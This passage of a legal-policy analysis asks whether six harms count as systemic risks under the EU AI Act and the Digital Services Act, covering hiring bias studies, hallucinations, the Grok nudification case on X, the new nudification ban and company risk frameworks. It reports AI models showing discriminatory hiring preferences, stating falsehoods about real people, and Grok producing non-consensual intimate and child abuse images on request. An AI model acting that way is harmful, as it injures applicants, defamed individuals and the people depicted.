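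A fourth, practical question is whether one provider could reduce the harm by changing its own model. A risk can be systemic even if no provider can do this. But Article 55 of the EU AI Act puts the duty to mitigate systemic risks, "including their sources", on each provider separately. For harms that no provider can reduce alone, that duty will lead to little more than an assessment.

Most of the verdicts depend on how strictly one reads specificity. On the better reading, a risk counts only if it is significantly higher in the most advanced models than in others. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, the experts who chaired the drafting of the Code's Safety and Security chapter urged the Commission to make a strict reading official by announcing that the duties apply only to risks "specific to the frontier of capabilities".

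### A longer list from the academic literature

Academic writing on systemic risk from AI covers far more than the four risks named in the Code. Risto Uuk and colleagues searched three databases for work on AI and terms such as "structural risk" and "societal harm", and kept 86 of the 1,781 documents they screened. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* sorts the risks in those documents into 13 categories: control, democracy, discrimination, economy, environment, fundamental rights, governance, harms to non-humans, information, irreversible change, power, security and warfare.

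Five of the six test cases have an obvious place on that list. Labour-market disruption comes under "economy", and dependence on a few companies comes under "power". Emotional dependence on chatbots has no category of its own, although "irreversible change" includes lasting damage to human relationships.

Uuk and colleagues adopted the Act's definition of systemic risk, but they did not check whether each risk is specific to advanced models, and they say they did not judge how plausible the risks are. Their list is therefore weak evidence of what the Act covers, though it is good evidence of what scholars worry about. They also found that systemic risks rarely have a single source and tend to build up gradually. If so, a legal duty that applies to each provider separately will often miss them.

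*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) stays closer to the legal text. It sorts the systemic risks that the Act mentions into four categories for its participants: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, chemical and other serious threats to public health, and harmful bias and discrimination. Discrimination was also a separate category in the Code's first two drafts.

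### Discrimination at scale

Hacker and colleagues applied the definition to three harms and concluded that large-scale discrimination qualifies. They concede that the research on bias and model size is mixed. Some techniques that developers use on large models reduce explicit bias, while implicit bias seems to grow with size in the Llama and GPT families. They therefore argue mainly that the most advanced models end up in more products and that people trust them more, so whatever bias remains does more damage.

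Recent hiring tests give the first part of that argument little support. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, tested 14 models released between May 2023 and April 2026. They gave each model 24,024 pairs of invented candidates for real entry-level jobs in the United States. The candidates in each pair were identical except for their names, which were typical of either Black or White Americans, and the model had to answer yes or no to offering a phone interview.

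The only 2023 model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, favoured White names by 2.12 percentage points, compared with 1.6 points among human recruiters at 108 large companies in an earlier experiment. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured White names. Some showed no gap and others favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points. The 2023 model also favoured men, while most later models favoured women.

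A gap in favour of Black applicants is still discrimination, so the later models are not all fair. But the results are evidence against the bias being specific to high-impact capabilities, because the largest racial gap after 2023 came from a small Llama model, while a larger and newer Llama showed none.

Most of the 14 models tested are the smaller and cheaper versions in their makers' ranges, so the results may not hold for the best models. Gao and colleagues suspect that the change came from post-training, the later stage of training in which developers shape how a model behaves, but they did not vary the training themselves to check. The test also used American names, so it is weak evidence of how a model would treat, say, Roma or Turkish applicants in Europe.

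Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) reached a similar result in *Can AI Judge You?*, using 210 résumés for 14 kinds of job. They varied names that signal race or ethnicity, and Indian surnames associated with particular castes, and found little or no bias in any of the four models they tested.

*Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) examines age discrimination as well as race and gender, and what happens when many employers use similar models. It tests ten openly available models from ten developers, each both as a base model, which has only learned to predict text, and after post-training. For each of 760 vacancies in 76 graduate occupations, the models chose which of two invented applicants to call back. The researchers changed one applicant's name and graduation year to signal race, gender and age, and repeated each variation 20 times.

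Nearly all the models preferred younger applicants, and post-training strengthened this preference in eight of the ten. In the finished models, older applicants were between 1.2 and 12.7 percentage points less likely to get a callback, depending on the model.

The researchers counted the applicants whom at least nine of the ten models usually rejected. These made up 5.6% of applicants with the base models and 17.3% with the finished ones. If each model had tossed a coin for each applicant, the share would have been about 1%. With the finished models, the share was 20.1% for older applicants and 14.5% for younger ones.

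This study comes closer than any other in this debate to measuring the hiring case, in which an applicant gets the same judgement from one employer after another. It doesn't show that anyone missed out on a job, because the applicants were invented, each competed against a single fixed rival, and no employer took part.

Most of the increase in shared rejections occurred because post-training made the models better at matching qualifications to vacancies, and so they agreed more often on the stronger candidate. An employer who picks the stronger candidate does nothing wrong. The discrimination is in the gap of almost six points between older and younger applicants.

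The experiment can support either answer to the legal test. The ten models have between 14 and 35 billion parameters and are far from the frontier, so the harm doesn't require a frontier model. But shared rejections rose because the models became more capable. If that trend continued up to the largest models, the risk would grow with capability, as the risk-level reading requires. Bone and colleagues did not test whether it does. A provider would have to test this before it could honestly rule out discrimination.

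### Does wide use make bias specific to top models?

Hacker and colleagues would reply that the rate of bias matters less than the number of people it reaches. The Code offers some support for this view, since under its recitals signatories are to take current adoption rates into account when they identify systemic risks.

Wide use can make a harm large, but the Act asks whether the risk is specific to a model's capabilities. Based on figures from Gao and colleagues, if employers screened 1,000 Black and 1,000 White applicants with GPT-3.5-turbo, about 21 more White applicants than Black ones would get a callback. With GPT-4o-mini, which OpenAI released a year later, about six more Black applicants would. The newer model would have to screen three and a half times as many people to distort as many decisions. If it did, its popularity rather than its capabilities would explain the extra harm,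 and the older model would have done more harm if used as widely.

It is also unclear whether employers use the most advanced models for this work. Sorting thousands of CVs is cheap, and a small model may do it well enough.

Their point about trust is better. If recruiters check a weak model's ranking but accept a strong model's without looking, the same bias will do more harm in the strong model because of its quality. An experiment could test this by giving recruiters rankings from both models and counting how often they overrule each, but Hacker and colleagues cite no such result.

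AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, may offer another way to meet the legal test. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes an agent that runs a whole recruitment process, deciding how to filter candidates and which tools to use to check them, while people see little of what it does. Older models could not do this reliably, so bias in those decisions might well be specific to advanced capabilities. This is probably the strongest argument that discrimination qualifies, but the paper presents it as a possibility and does not measure it. It concludes that it is uncertain whether discriminatory outcomes will count as systemic risks, especially when they come from models behind the frontier.

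Discrimination meets the other two conditions much more easily. Bias in hiring and lending directly distorts markets, and it spreads down the value chain with the model. A single tool can have enormous reach. According to Gao and colleagues, virtually all Fortune 500 companies use screening software from Workday. In June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday must face claims that its software discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers. The claims are unproven, and they target the software company. A European applicant would probably also sue the software company first, no matter how much of the bias came from the underlying model.

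A provider can do a lot to reduce bias in its own model. The racial gap in OpenAI's models shrank from 2.12 points in 2023 to nothing measurable in a 2026 model, although nobody outside the company can tell how much of that was deliberate. Shared rejections are harder to address, and Bone and colleagues note that a single firm would struggle even to notice them because it would have to compare its decisions with everyone else's. They want regulators to run standard audits across firms. They also suggest that developers build their own post-training data instead of relying on the same public collections, a step a provider could take alone.

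On this evidence, discrimination is a serious candidate, but Hacker and colleagues are too confident in saying that it qualifies. They also cite the Code's mention of discrimination, but the Code only obliges signatories to consider the risk and leaves them free to reject it.

### Mass errors in public information

Hacker and colleagues are much more doubtful about hallucinations. Error rates have fallen as models have improved, so on the risk-level reading the risk looks lower in the best models. They see at best "a narrow road" to recognizing hallucinations as a systemic risk, if frontier models state falsehoods so convincingly, or with such plausible sources, that people act on them more often.

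Their figures are for old models. One study they cite, on using chatbots for systematic reviews of research, found hallucination rates of 40% for GPT-3.5 and 29% for GPT-4.

An error rate also combines how much a model knows with how often it guesses when it doesn't know. Suppose one model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and guesses on 60% of the rest, while another answers 40 correctly and guesses on 10% of the rest. Both give six false answers.

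The first model has far more knowledge, yet it gives just as many false answers. Knowledge grows with capability, but a model's tendency to guess may depend more on how its developer trains it. If so, it is hard to call a risk from guessing specific to high-impact capabilities.

Error rates can't show whether anyone believed a false answer or whether public information got worse. Researchers would have to track what readers did with the answers to find that out.

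Hacker and colleagues do not apply their argument about wide use to hallucinations, and they don't explain why. If broad adoption and user trust make bias specific to the most advanced models, they should do the same for falsehoods, since the same popular models produce both. Hallucinations would then qualify as easily as discrimination. If a falling error rate rules out hallucinations, the shrinking racial gap in hiring should count against discrimination too. This second, stricter approach fits the Act better, so the inconsistency is more a reason to doubt their verdict on discrimination than to include hallucinations.

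The rest of the definition is easier to meet. Errors pass from a model into the products that other companies build on it, some of which are expensive. Hacker and colleagues cite a study that found hallucination rates of 17% and 33% in legal research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters. Mistakes in paid professional products clearly affect a market, but the effect is less clear for falsehoods about elections or private individuals, where the provider could rely on the narrow reading of "Union market".

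Whether a harm is systemic also depends on its scale. ChatGPT once falsely linked a Norwegian man to the murder of children. This seriously wronged him, but Hacker and colleagues doubt that such a case is systemic if it remains exceptional. They think hallucinations become systemic when there are enough of them to erode trust in shared sources of information, including evidence in court.

A provider could probably reduce this harm more easily than any other on the list by training its model to answer "I don't know" when it lacks the information, which would benefit every product built on the model. Yet the provider can probably leave the harm out of its systemic risk assessment, because better models make fewer errors. Hacker and colleagues point out that the Act's rules for high-risk systems would catch errors in some products but not in most ordinary chatbots. They call this a regulatory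 gap, which is correct for this harm.

### Emotional dependence on chatbots

There is less evidence on this harm. Bengio and colleagues report signs of increased loneliness, but only in a small share of companion app users.

Such signs may mean that chatbots make people lonely, that lonely people turn to chatbots, or both. People can also use a companion app without depending on it, and many may use it as they would a game.

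Specificity is also uncertain. A model that remembers months of conversation and responds with more tact may be harder to give up. But people also formed attachments to much simpler chatbots, and a companion app has little need for advanced mathematical ability. To settle this, researchers would have to randomly assign people to the same app running on a strong or a weak model, then follow them for several months. Without such evidence, a provider could reasonably conclude that the risk is not specific to its best model.

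The harm also fits the market condition poorly, because it is mainly to health. A provider using the narrow reading would accept a market impact only if it saw lost working days or treatment costs. The condition that the risk can spread is easier to meet where companion apps run on another company's general-purpose model.

Other provisions might cover part of this harm. The Code already names harmful manipulation, and a chatbot that uses guilt to stop users from logging off could come close to its definition. A chatbot that is just pleasant company would not, even if its users came to rely on it heavily. Signatories must also report serious harm to a person's mental health within 15 days of learning that their model was involved, but that rule will cover individual crises, not a gradual rise in loneliness.

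A provider could reduce the harm by changing how its chatbot behaves. But its most attached users might then move to a rival, so the effect on overall loneliness could be much smaller than the effect among that app's users.

### Dependence on a few providers

Dependence easily satisfies the market condition. If hospitals, banks and ministries rely on three companies, a price rise or an outage at one of those companies will affect the Union market. Dependence also spreads through the value chain, because the customers of every firm that builds on a model come to depend on that model too. Hacker and colleagues describe this as a monoculture, where one fault in a shared model can disrupt hundreds of products at once. They tested their three examples against the Act's definition, but not monoculture.

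As in the hospital example, specificity depends on whether weaker models could do the same work. If they could, the dependence results from contracts, habits and the cost of moving data. A provider could test this by running its customers' typical tasks on weaker models and counting how many of those models perform acceptably. Dependence may qualify as a systemic risk when a new model comes out and stop qualifying a year later because rivals have caught up, even though customers have by then rebuilt their work around the first supplier.

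Bone and colleagues' experiment also casts doubt on the remedy of using more suppliers. Their ten developers included Google, IBM, Alibaba, Mistral and an institute in the United Arab Emirates, yet the finished models still made choices much more similar to one another than the base models did. Customers across an economy could spread their contracts over ten companies and get nearly the same judgement from all of them. However, the experiment measured only agreement between models, not what customers buy or how hard it would be for them to switch.

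Gardhouse and colleagues think that, at the level of models, the Act is "effectively silent" on who shares in the benefits of AI agents, and that its transparency duties reveal little about how agents may concentrate power. This fairly describes the Act's articles, but the Code asks signatories to consider concentration of power. A provider that accepted concentration of power as a systemic risk would be committing to reduce its own customers' loyalty. It could make data easier to export, but changing the model would not give those customers another supplier.

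### Job loss

The evidence on job loss is also preliminary. Bengio and colleagues found signs that employers in some occupations, such as writing, are hiring fewer beginners, but no effect on overall employment.

Even a clear fall in junior hiring would not show that AI had caused it. Higher interest rates, or a correction after heavy hiring during the pandemic, could also slow recruitment. A job that an employer never advertises leaves no record linking it to a particular model.

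Job loss may still meet the specificity requirement more easily than discrimination does. A model has to be good at a job to replace the person who does it, so the risk should rise with capability. If a new frontier model can do a junior analyst's work and older models cannot, the frontier model poses a greater threat to that job. This argument is strongest when a model is new. Most employers will probably automate a job later, when cheaper models can do it too, and by then the risk will no longer be specific to frontier models.

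The market condition is no obstacle, because employment is a market. The harm is less certain to meet the condition on spread, because each employer decides separately not to hire. A provider could also question whether society is harmed at all if the same technology makes other people richer. This would not resolve a concern reported by Gardhouse and colleagues, that advanced AI may close off the usual ways people with few resources acquire skills and move up.

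Job loss is nearly the opposite case from hallucination. The risk plausibly grows with model capability, but a provider can do almost nothing about it except make the model less useful. Governments could do more, for example by paying firms to train beginners.

### Environmental damage

Hacker and colleagues conclude that environmental harm qualifies, because the largest models use disproportionately more energy and water, especially "reasoning" models that work for longer on each answer. This is their best argument on specificity, though a defender of the strict reading could say that energy use is part of producing a capability and not a risk that the capability creates. They support their claim of market impact with research by the European Environment Agency and the European Central Bank. They do not discuss whether the harm spreads through the value chain. More products mean more electricity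 use, but the damage comes from power stations and data centres and does not pass from one product to the next. A provider can reduce its own share of the damage with more efficient models and cleaner power.

### The verdicts

On current evidence, none of the six harms clearly meets every condition.

| Harm | Verdict | Weakest link |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination at scale | Arguable; meets the market and spread conditions | No good evidence that the best models discriminate more than weaker ones |
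| Mass errors in public information | Probably fails, although providers could reduce it most easily | Error rates fall as models improve |
| Emotional dependence on chatbots | Probably fails as a separate risk; partly covered by harmful manipulation | No evidence that it depends on advanced capabilities |
| Dependence on a few providers | Can qualify while no weaker model does the same work | Often results from contracts and switching costs, which a change to the model won't fix |
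| Job loss | Could qualify for new capabilities; doubtful on spread | No single provider can reduce it |
| Environmental damage | Doubtful, despite a fair case on specificity | The harm does not pass through the value chain |

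## Does the Digital Services Act's version of systemic risk cover these harms better?

The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, also regulates systemic risk. It has used the term since 2022, and its version fits several of the six test cases better than the AI Act's. In both laws, the term comes from banking, where it has a fairly precise meaning.

### What the term means in finance

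In finance, systemic risk is the danger that one failure will spread through connected institutions and threaten the whole system. Suppose bank A collapses owing €10 billion to bank B, which has only €8 billion of capital. If lenders recover nothing, B fails too. B owes €6 billion to bank C, which has €5 billion of capital, so C also fails, although it never dealt with A. If B had lent A only €7 billion, B could have absorbed the loss and C would not have failed.

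Economists developed the concept of systemic risk by studying the bank runs of the 1930s. Hacker and colleagues quote one of the most cited definitions, Kaufman and Scott's, which describes it as the risk of "breakdowns in an entire system, as opposed to breakdowns in individual parts". After the 2008 financial crisis, the EU set up the European Systemic Risk Board to watch for such breakdowns. Article 2(c) of its founding regulation defines systemic risk as a risk of disruption in the financial system that could have "serious negative consequences for the internal market and the real economy".

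The AI Act kept the ideas of large scale and spread. Its requirement of a significant impact on the Union market also resembles the Board's reference to the internal market. Hacker and colleagues think this requirement suits finance better than AI.

The AI Act treats what a model can do as the source of systemic risk, whereas in banking the source is the connections between firms. A supervisor who examined bank C alone would have found nothing wrong, because the danger lay in who owed what to whom. Under the AI Act, each provider assesses its own models, and connections matter only afterwards, as the value chain along which a harm spreads. Hacker and colleagues object that this contradicts decades of research on systemic risk. The objection is fair, since several of the harms that worry them come from connections, such as many firms' models failing in the same way at once. In the legislators'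 defence, connections are harder to measure in AI, because banks record their debts in euros but nobody keeps a similar record of which companies rely on which models.

### How the Digital Services Act differs from the AI Act

The Digital Services Act places extra duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. There were 28 of them by the end of August 2026, according to Xinhua's *EU puts ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under additional regulatory requirements* (2026). Each must assess the systemic risks of its service at least once a year, take measures to reduce them, and pay for an independent audit. Article 34 lists four categories of risk:

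- the spread of illegal content;
- negative effects on fundamental rights, expressly including non-discrimination;
- negative effects on civic discourse, elections and public security;
- negative effects on public health, minors, and people's physical and mental well-being, along with gender-based violence.

| | Digital Services Act | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger for the duties | 45 million monthly users in the EU | High-impact capabilities, or designation by the Commission |
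| Definition of systemic risk | None, only the four categories | Article 3(65), which sets conditions that every risk must meet |
| Market condition | None | Significant impact on the Union market |
| Direction of spread | Between the users of a service | From a model into the products built on it |
| Maximum fine | 6% of global turnover | 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

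The Digital Services Act's extra duties depend on the number of users, so a platform keeps them for as long as it stays popular, however old its technology. A frontier model can drop out of the AI Act's category when better ones appear. The Digital Services Act also has no market condition in its version of systemic risk, although both laws rest on Article 114 of the EU treaty. The need for a legal basis in the internal market therefore cannot have forced legislators to put a market condition in the AI Act.

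Palumbo (2026), in *Charting systemic risk management as a regulatory paradigm in EU digital legislation*, argues that the AI Act's and the Digital Services Act's notions of systemic risk differ little in practice. Both laws serve the internal market, so a risk "in the Union" (Digital Services Act) and an impact "on the Union market" (AI Act) may amount to the same thing. Palumbo reads the Digital Services Act's list of interests as open-ended, and the AI Act's list is almost as open because it includes the vague phrase "society as a whole".

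That is plausible for the market condition, but it understates the importance of the AI Act's specificity requirement, which has no counterpart in the Digital Services Act. The European Commission can act against a platform without showing that the platform's technology is more advanced than anyone else's. Most of the six harms have difficulty meeting the AI Act's requirement.

### The six harms on large platforms

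The Digital Services Act clearly covers three of the six harms better than the AI Act does, but only where they occur on a very large platform or search engine.

The Digital Services Act improves coverage most for emotional dependence. One of its recitals mentions behavioural addiction, and the Commission has begun to act on it. In February 2026 it issued preliminary findings that TikTok's design, including its infinite scroll, could put users into "autopilot mode" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). TikTok called the findings "categorically false" and said it would challenge them.

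The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* followed in November. According to Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, the concern this time is that the feed keeps recommending similar videos about sadness, isolation or body image to someone who has watched a few. Each video may be lawful and fairly harmless, but the sequence causes damage. This is close to a structural harm, except that one company designed the feed and can change it.

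Article 34 names discrimination, which covers cases such as a feed that shows engineering vacancies mostly to men. It does not cover the hiring case, because a CV-screening tool is neither a platform nor a search engine. Its maker therefore has no duties under Article 34, even if the tool rejects millions of applicants.

Hacker and colleagues place chatbots' false statements about candidates or voting under the category of elections, and false claims about individuals under fundamental rights. Both count as systemic risks under the Digital Services Act only when a large platform or search engine has built the model into its service.

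The case that the Digital Services Act covers environmental damage is weaker, because Article 34 does not mention it. Hacker and colleagues cite scholars who argue that climate change harms health and fundamental rights, and that platforms should therefore reduce their use of energy and water. A platform could answer that this reasoning would cover almost any industrial activity.

Job loss and dependence on a few providers do not fit naturally into the four categories. The Commission could try to use the open-ended reading, but it would have to link the harm to a platform's own service. A publisher's decision not to hire a junior copywriter, for example, has little to do with any platform's design.

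### Criticisms of the platform law

The Digital Services Act does not define systemic risk, so it is hard to say when a risk on a platform becomes systemic. Critics cited by Hacker and colleagues accept that this makes the law flexible, but warn that it also opens the meaning to political pressure and bargaining with the platforms. One of them, Griffin, stresses that turning broad values into concrete measures involves choices about those values and struggles over who makes the choices. Others, Loi, Fabbri and Ferrario, describe a "convergence problem", in which computer scientists, social scientists and lawyers can each legitimately model a risk to public debate yet reach incompatible results. Regulators and platforms then have no principled way to choose between the results.

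Pressure can also come from abroad. In late 2025 the Commission fined X, Elon Musk's social network, €120 million, its first penalty under the Digital Services Act. In September 2026 the US Justice Department applied to support X's court case to annul the fine, according to *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026). The fine was for breaches that included X's blue checkmarks, which regulators considered deceptive, but not for breaching the duties to assess and reduce systemic risks. The findings against TikTok are only preliminary, so they do not yet establish how far the four categories reach.

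Companies also assess their own risks, as they do under the AI Act. Palumbo adds that a platform need not reduce every risk it identifies, because the company chooses which risks to address and how, under the Commission's supervision. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) shows the result of this discretion. Meta had identified the risk of scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, some of them with AI-generated impersonations of public figures, but the risk stayed largely unchanged through Meta's first four annual reports. In December 2026 the Commission provisionally found that Meta had not assessed the risk adequately or done enough about it.

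The same case also shows an advantage of the Digital Services Act over the AI Act. Meta had to assess the risk each year and record its findings, which the Commission could compare with the state of Meta's platforms. Signatories of the Code do not have to explain to the AI Office why they rejected a particular unlisted risk unless the Office asks.

### ChatGPT as a search engine

On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. It was the first AI chatbot to receive such a status (Stanciuc, 2026, *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*). The Commission had been considering designating ChatGPT's search function, but its announcement names ChatGPT itself. According to Xinhua, the Commission designated the chatbot because it can respond to prompts and queries, including by searching the web.

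OpenAI had declared 159.1 million users in the EU, more than three and a half times the threshold, according to Rijo (2026), *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users*. The company has until January 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, although some press reports gave earlier dates.

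OpenAI will then have to assess ChatGPT's effects on mental well-being, minors, elections and fundamental rights, whether or not a weaker chatbot would have the same effects. This enforceable duty covers two of the test cases, emotional dependence and mass errors, for the most widely used chatbot. The designation does not cover a companion app with 10 million users in the EU, which is below the threshold, or a hiring tool that another company builds on an OpenAI model, which is not part of a search engine.

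### When both laws apply to one product

A model that runs inside a large platform or search engine can fall under both the AI Act and the Digital Services Act. Under Recital 118 of the AI Act, if the Digital Services Act's risk rules apply, the provider is presumed to have met the corresponding AI Act duties. This presumption doesn't hold if "significant systemic risks not covered by" the Digital Services Act emerge and are identified in the model.

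This suggests that the Digital Services Act would deal with mental health, elections and discrimination, while the AI Act would deal with dangers that the platform law was not written for, such as help with biological weapons. That is a sensible way to avoid duplicate paperwork, but it could leave some harms unassessed. OpenAI sells access to its models as well as running ChatGPT. If it assessed discrimination only among ChatGPT's users and then relied on the presumption, nobody would have assessed the same model's effect on job applicants when other companies use it for hiring. The presumption is better read as covering a model only as part of the platform, since that is the situation the recital describes. A recital also cannot create a binding presumption on its own.

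Hacker and colleagues add that the presumption works only if the platform's assessment includes effects that the model and the platform produce together. A degrading image that a model occasionally generates does limited harm if one person sees it, but a recommendation algorithm can put it in front of millions. A test of the model alone would miss this, as would a platform assessment that treated AI as just another feature.

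The Digital Omnibus on AI (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*) then gave the AI Office sole power to enforce the AI Act for AI systems that are, or are built into, a very large platform or search engine. The office also supervises most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, with exceptions such as critical infrastructure.

For products inside large platforms, however, the Omnibus makes the risk assessment, mitigation and audit under the Digital Services Act the "first point of entry". The AI Office can still investigate breaches of the AI Act afterwards, and the officials who enforce the Digital Services Act may ask for its opinion. But officials need the company's consent to use information from a case under one law to enforce the other. A company under investigation has little reason to agree, so the AI Office may have to gather the same evidence again.

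### Grok's images on X

The worst harm a model and a platform have caused together so far involved Grok, an AI chatbot built into X. In late 2025 and early 2026, users could type a simple request to have Grok undress real people in photographs, and the resulting images spread on X. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) puts the number of child sexual abuse images alone at 23,000 or more.

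The Commission opened an investigation under the Digital Services Act. At the time, it could not yet enforce the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models, and the AI Act's list of prohibited practices did not include fake nudes. Even with full powers, the Commission would have struggled to treat these images as a systemic risk under the AI Act, because older and weaker image generators also produce them.

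The Digital Services Act was a much better fit, since the images were illegal content and a danger to minors, and many of them were a form of gender-based violence. Yet X had published three annual risk reports without assessing Grok in any of them. Vergnolle examined the legal and technical links between the two services and concluded that Grok is either part of X or a related system, and that the reports should have covered it. In the reports, X also treated the protection of minors mostly as a matter of checking users' ages, and in one it rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item".

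The Commission had not closed the investigation by early December 2026, and it does not appear to have published any findings on Grok. Vergnolle argues that if the Commission cannot secure real consequences here, where the content is plainly illegal, it will struggle with contested harms such as disinformation and addictive design. There is some reason to doubt this, because the Commission reached its findings on TikTok's addictive design without waiting for the Grok case. Her point about scope is stronger. A self-assessment is worth little if the company can leave out its riskiest product, and a decision on what counts as a "related system" would help with every chatbot a platform adds later.

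### The new ban

Legislators also responded with a prohibition. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, led it through the Omnibus negotiations, according to Irish Legal News' *EU ban on AI 'nudifier' apps takes effect after McNamara-led push*. The recitals refer to the widespread use of AI systems that generate such material, without mentioning Grok. They describe the material as sexual violence that the technology enables "at scale" and say that providers needed clarity about their obligations.

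The ban has applied since 2 December 2026, as the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026) announced. It covers realistic intimate images of identifiable people who have not consented, and child sexual abuse material. A company may not put a system on the market in either of two situations:

- producing such material is the system's purpose;
- producing it is a foreseeable and reproducible result that needs no significant technical modification, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards.

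The Act also bans deployers from using any system to make such material. It does not count people acting privately as deployers, though other laws, including criminal law, may apply to them.

Grok as it worked in early 2026 would probably have failed the test of foreseeable results, since users could get the images with a sentence of plain text. The dispute would be about safeguards, and Vergnolle cites reports that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. But for adults the ban covers only images that expose intimate parts or show sexually explicit activity, so it does not cover a system that puts a real woman in a bikini against her will. The Digital Services Act could still apply to such images on a large platform.

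The ban is far easier to enforce than the rules on systemic risk because it needs no compute threshold, comparison with weaker models or proof of market impact. Legislators could write it because they could describe the forbidden output precisely. They could not ban a hospital's dependence on its supplier this way, because every individual output may be useful.

Vergnolle wonders whether the EU needed a new rule or only firmer use of the old ones. For X, the old ones were probably enough. They were not enough for small websites that exist only to make fake nude images of people, because the Digital Services Act does not require sites with fewer than 45 million users to assess systemic risks. Those sites are also hard to remove. Benton (2026) reported in *The EU ban on sexualised AI deepfake apps takes effect* that the Commission asked Apple, Google and Meta on the day the ban took effect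 how they keep such apps off their platforms. A day later, people in the EU could still open nine of the ten most popular sites, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (2026).

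## What have companies and the AI Office done with the category so far?

The rules on systemic risk take longer to enforce than the ban on nudification apps because the European Commission starts from companies' own assessments. By early December 2026, the largest signatories had published risk frameworks and the AI Office had sent two rounds of formal questions. There was no public sign that anyone had treated a harm outside the Code's four named risks as systemic.

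### Who signed the Code

In September 2026 the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) page listed 21 companies that had signed all three chapters, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The list used to be longer. Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reported about 26 initial signatories. Accexible was still listed in April 2026 but had been removed by September, and the Commission's page gives no reason.

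Few of the 21 companies provide models with systemic risk, so most of them don't have to look for unlisted risks. Fastweb, an Italian telecoms company, signed the same chapter as OpenAI but has nothing to do under it unless it develops a model with systemic risk.

Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, as Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) had reported it would. It must show by other means that it meets the Act's rules on transparency and copyright. The chapter xAI signed also covers unlisted risks, so the company had agreed to consider risks to fundamental rights and public mental health months before its chatbot Grok began undressing people in photographs on request. Whether xAI considered those risks in a report to the AI Office is not public.

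Meta refused to sign the Code of Practice. Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek had not signed by January 2026, according to the encyclopedia entry *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, and none of them was on the Commission's list of signatories in September. Article 55 still binds these companies if their models are in the systemic-risk class, but it gives no examples of risks, so they could overlook discrimination or concentration of power more easily than signatories could.

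The signatories have also set up a Signatory Taskforce, which the AI Office chairs, to help them apply the Code consistently. The taskforce would be a natural place to agree on how to treat unlisted risks, but it does not appear to have published anything on the subject.

### What the companies have published

Only the AI Office receives the full frameworks and Model Reports, so a company's public framework is partial evidence of what it has assessed.

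OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) is the most direct company response to the Code. It explains how OpenAI meets its obligations under the Code and a similar Californian law. Its introduction lists the Code's four specified risks as "key risk categories". The word "including" before the list leaves room for others, but the introduction names no fifth category.

In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the capabilities its Preparedness Framework tracks. The Code named harmful manipulation as a mandatory risk in July, and OpenAI then included manipulation in the document it wrote for regulators. OpenAI still describes the older Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own framework in September 2025.

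Either company may have had other reasons, but the timing suggests that companies more readily add a risk to their frameworks once the Code names it. If so, the chairs' decision to take discrimination off the mandatory list in March 2025 made companies less likely to include it.

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) compares eight AI companies' practices with the Code and identifies frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. The table below lists those five alongside OpenAI's newer document. Companies revise these texts often, so the 2025 entries describe them as they stood around the Code's first months.

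| Framework | Weapons of mass destruction | Cyber offence | Loss of control | Manipulation | Unlisted social risk with its own criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2 (April 2025) | yes | yes | partly, through AI self-improvement | no | no |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 2.2 (May 2025) | yes | under study, no threshold | partly, through automated AI research | no | no |
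| Meta, Frontier AI Framework 1.1 (July 2025), not a signatory | chemical and biological | yes | no | no | no |
| xAI, Risk Management Framework (August 2025) | yes | yes | yes | no separate category | no |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework 3.0 (September 2025) | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework (2026) | yes | yes | yes | yes | none named |

The OpenAI and Anthropic documents from spring 2025 came before the Code, so their gaps are not evidence of how either company interprets it. The last column shows that even the frameworks that came after the Code set no criteria for discrimination, dependence on a supplier or any other harm to society outside the four.

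OpenAI's definition of systemic risk may rule out such harms. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI defines it as a scenario in which a model could foreseeably cause more than 50 deaths, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. If a biased hiring model cost 100,000 applicants €15,000 each in lost wages, the total would be €1.5 billion, but lost wages are not property damage and the losses would not come from a single incident. None of the six test cases would easily meet OpenAI's definition.

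That would be much narrower than Article 3(65), which sets no minimum number of deaths and does not require the harm to come from a single incident. But Blockport may have merged two definitions. The figures closely resemble California's threshold for a "catastrophic risk", a term that OpenAI's introduction mentions separately from the Code's systemic risks. It would be unfair to treat the figures as OpenAI's reading of EU law without a clearer statement from the company.

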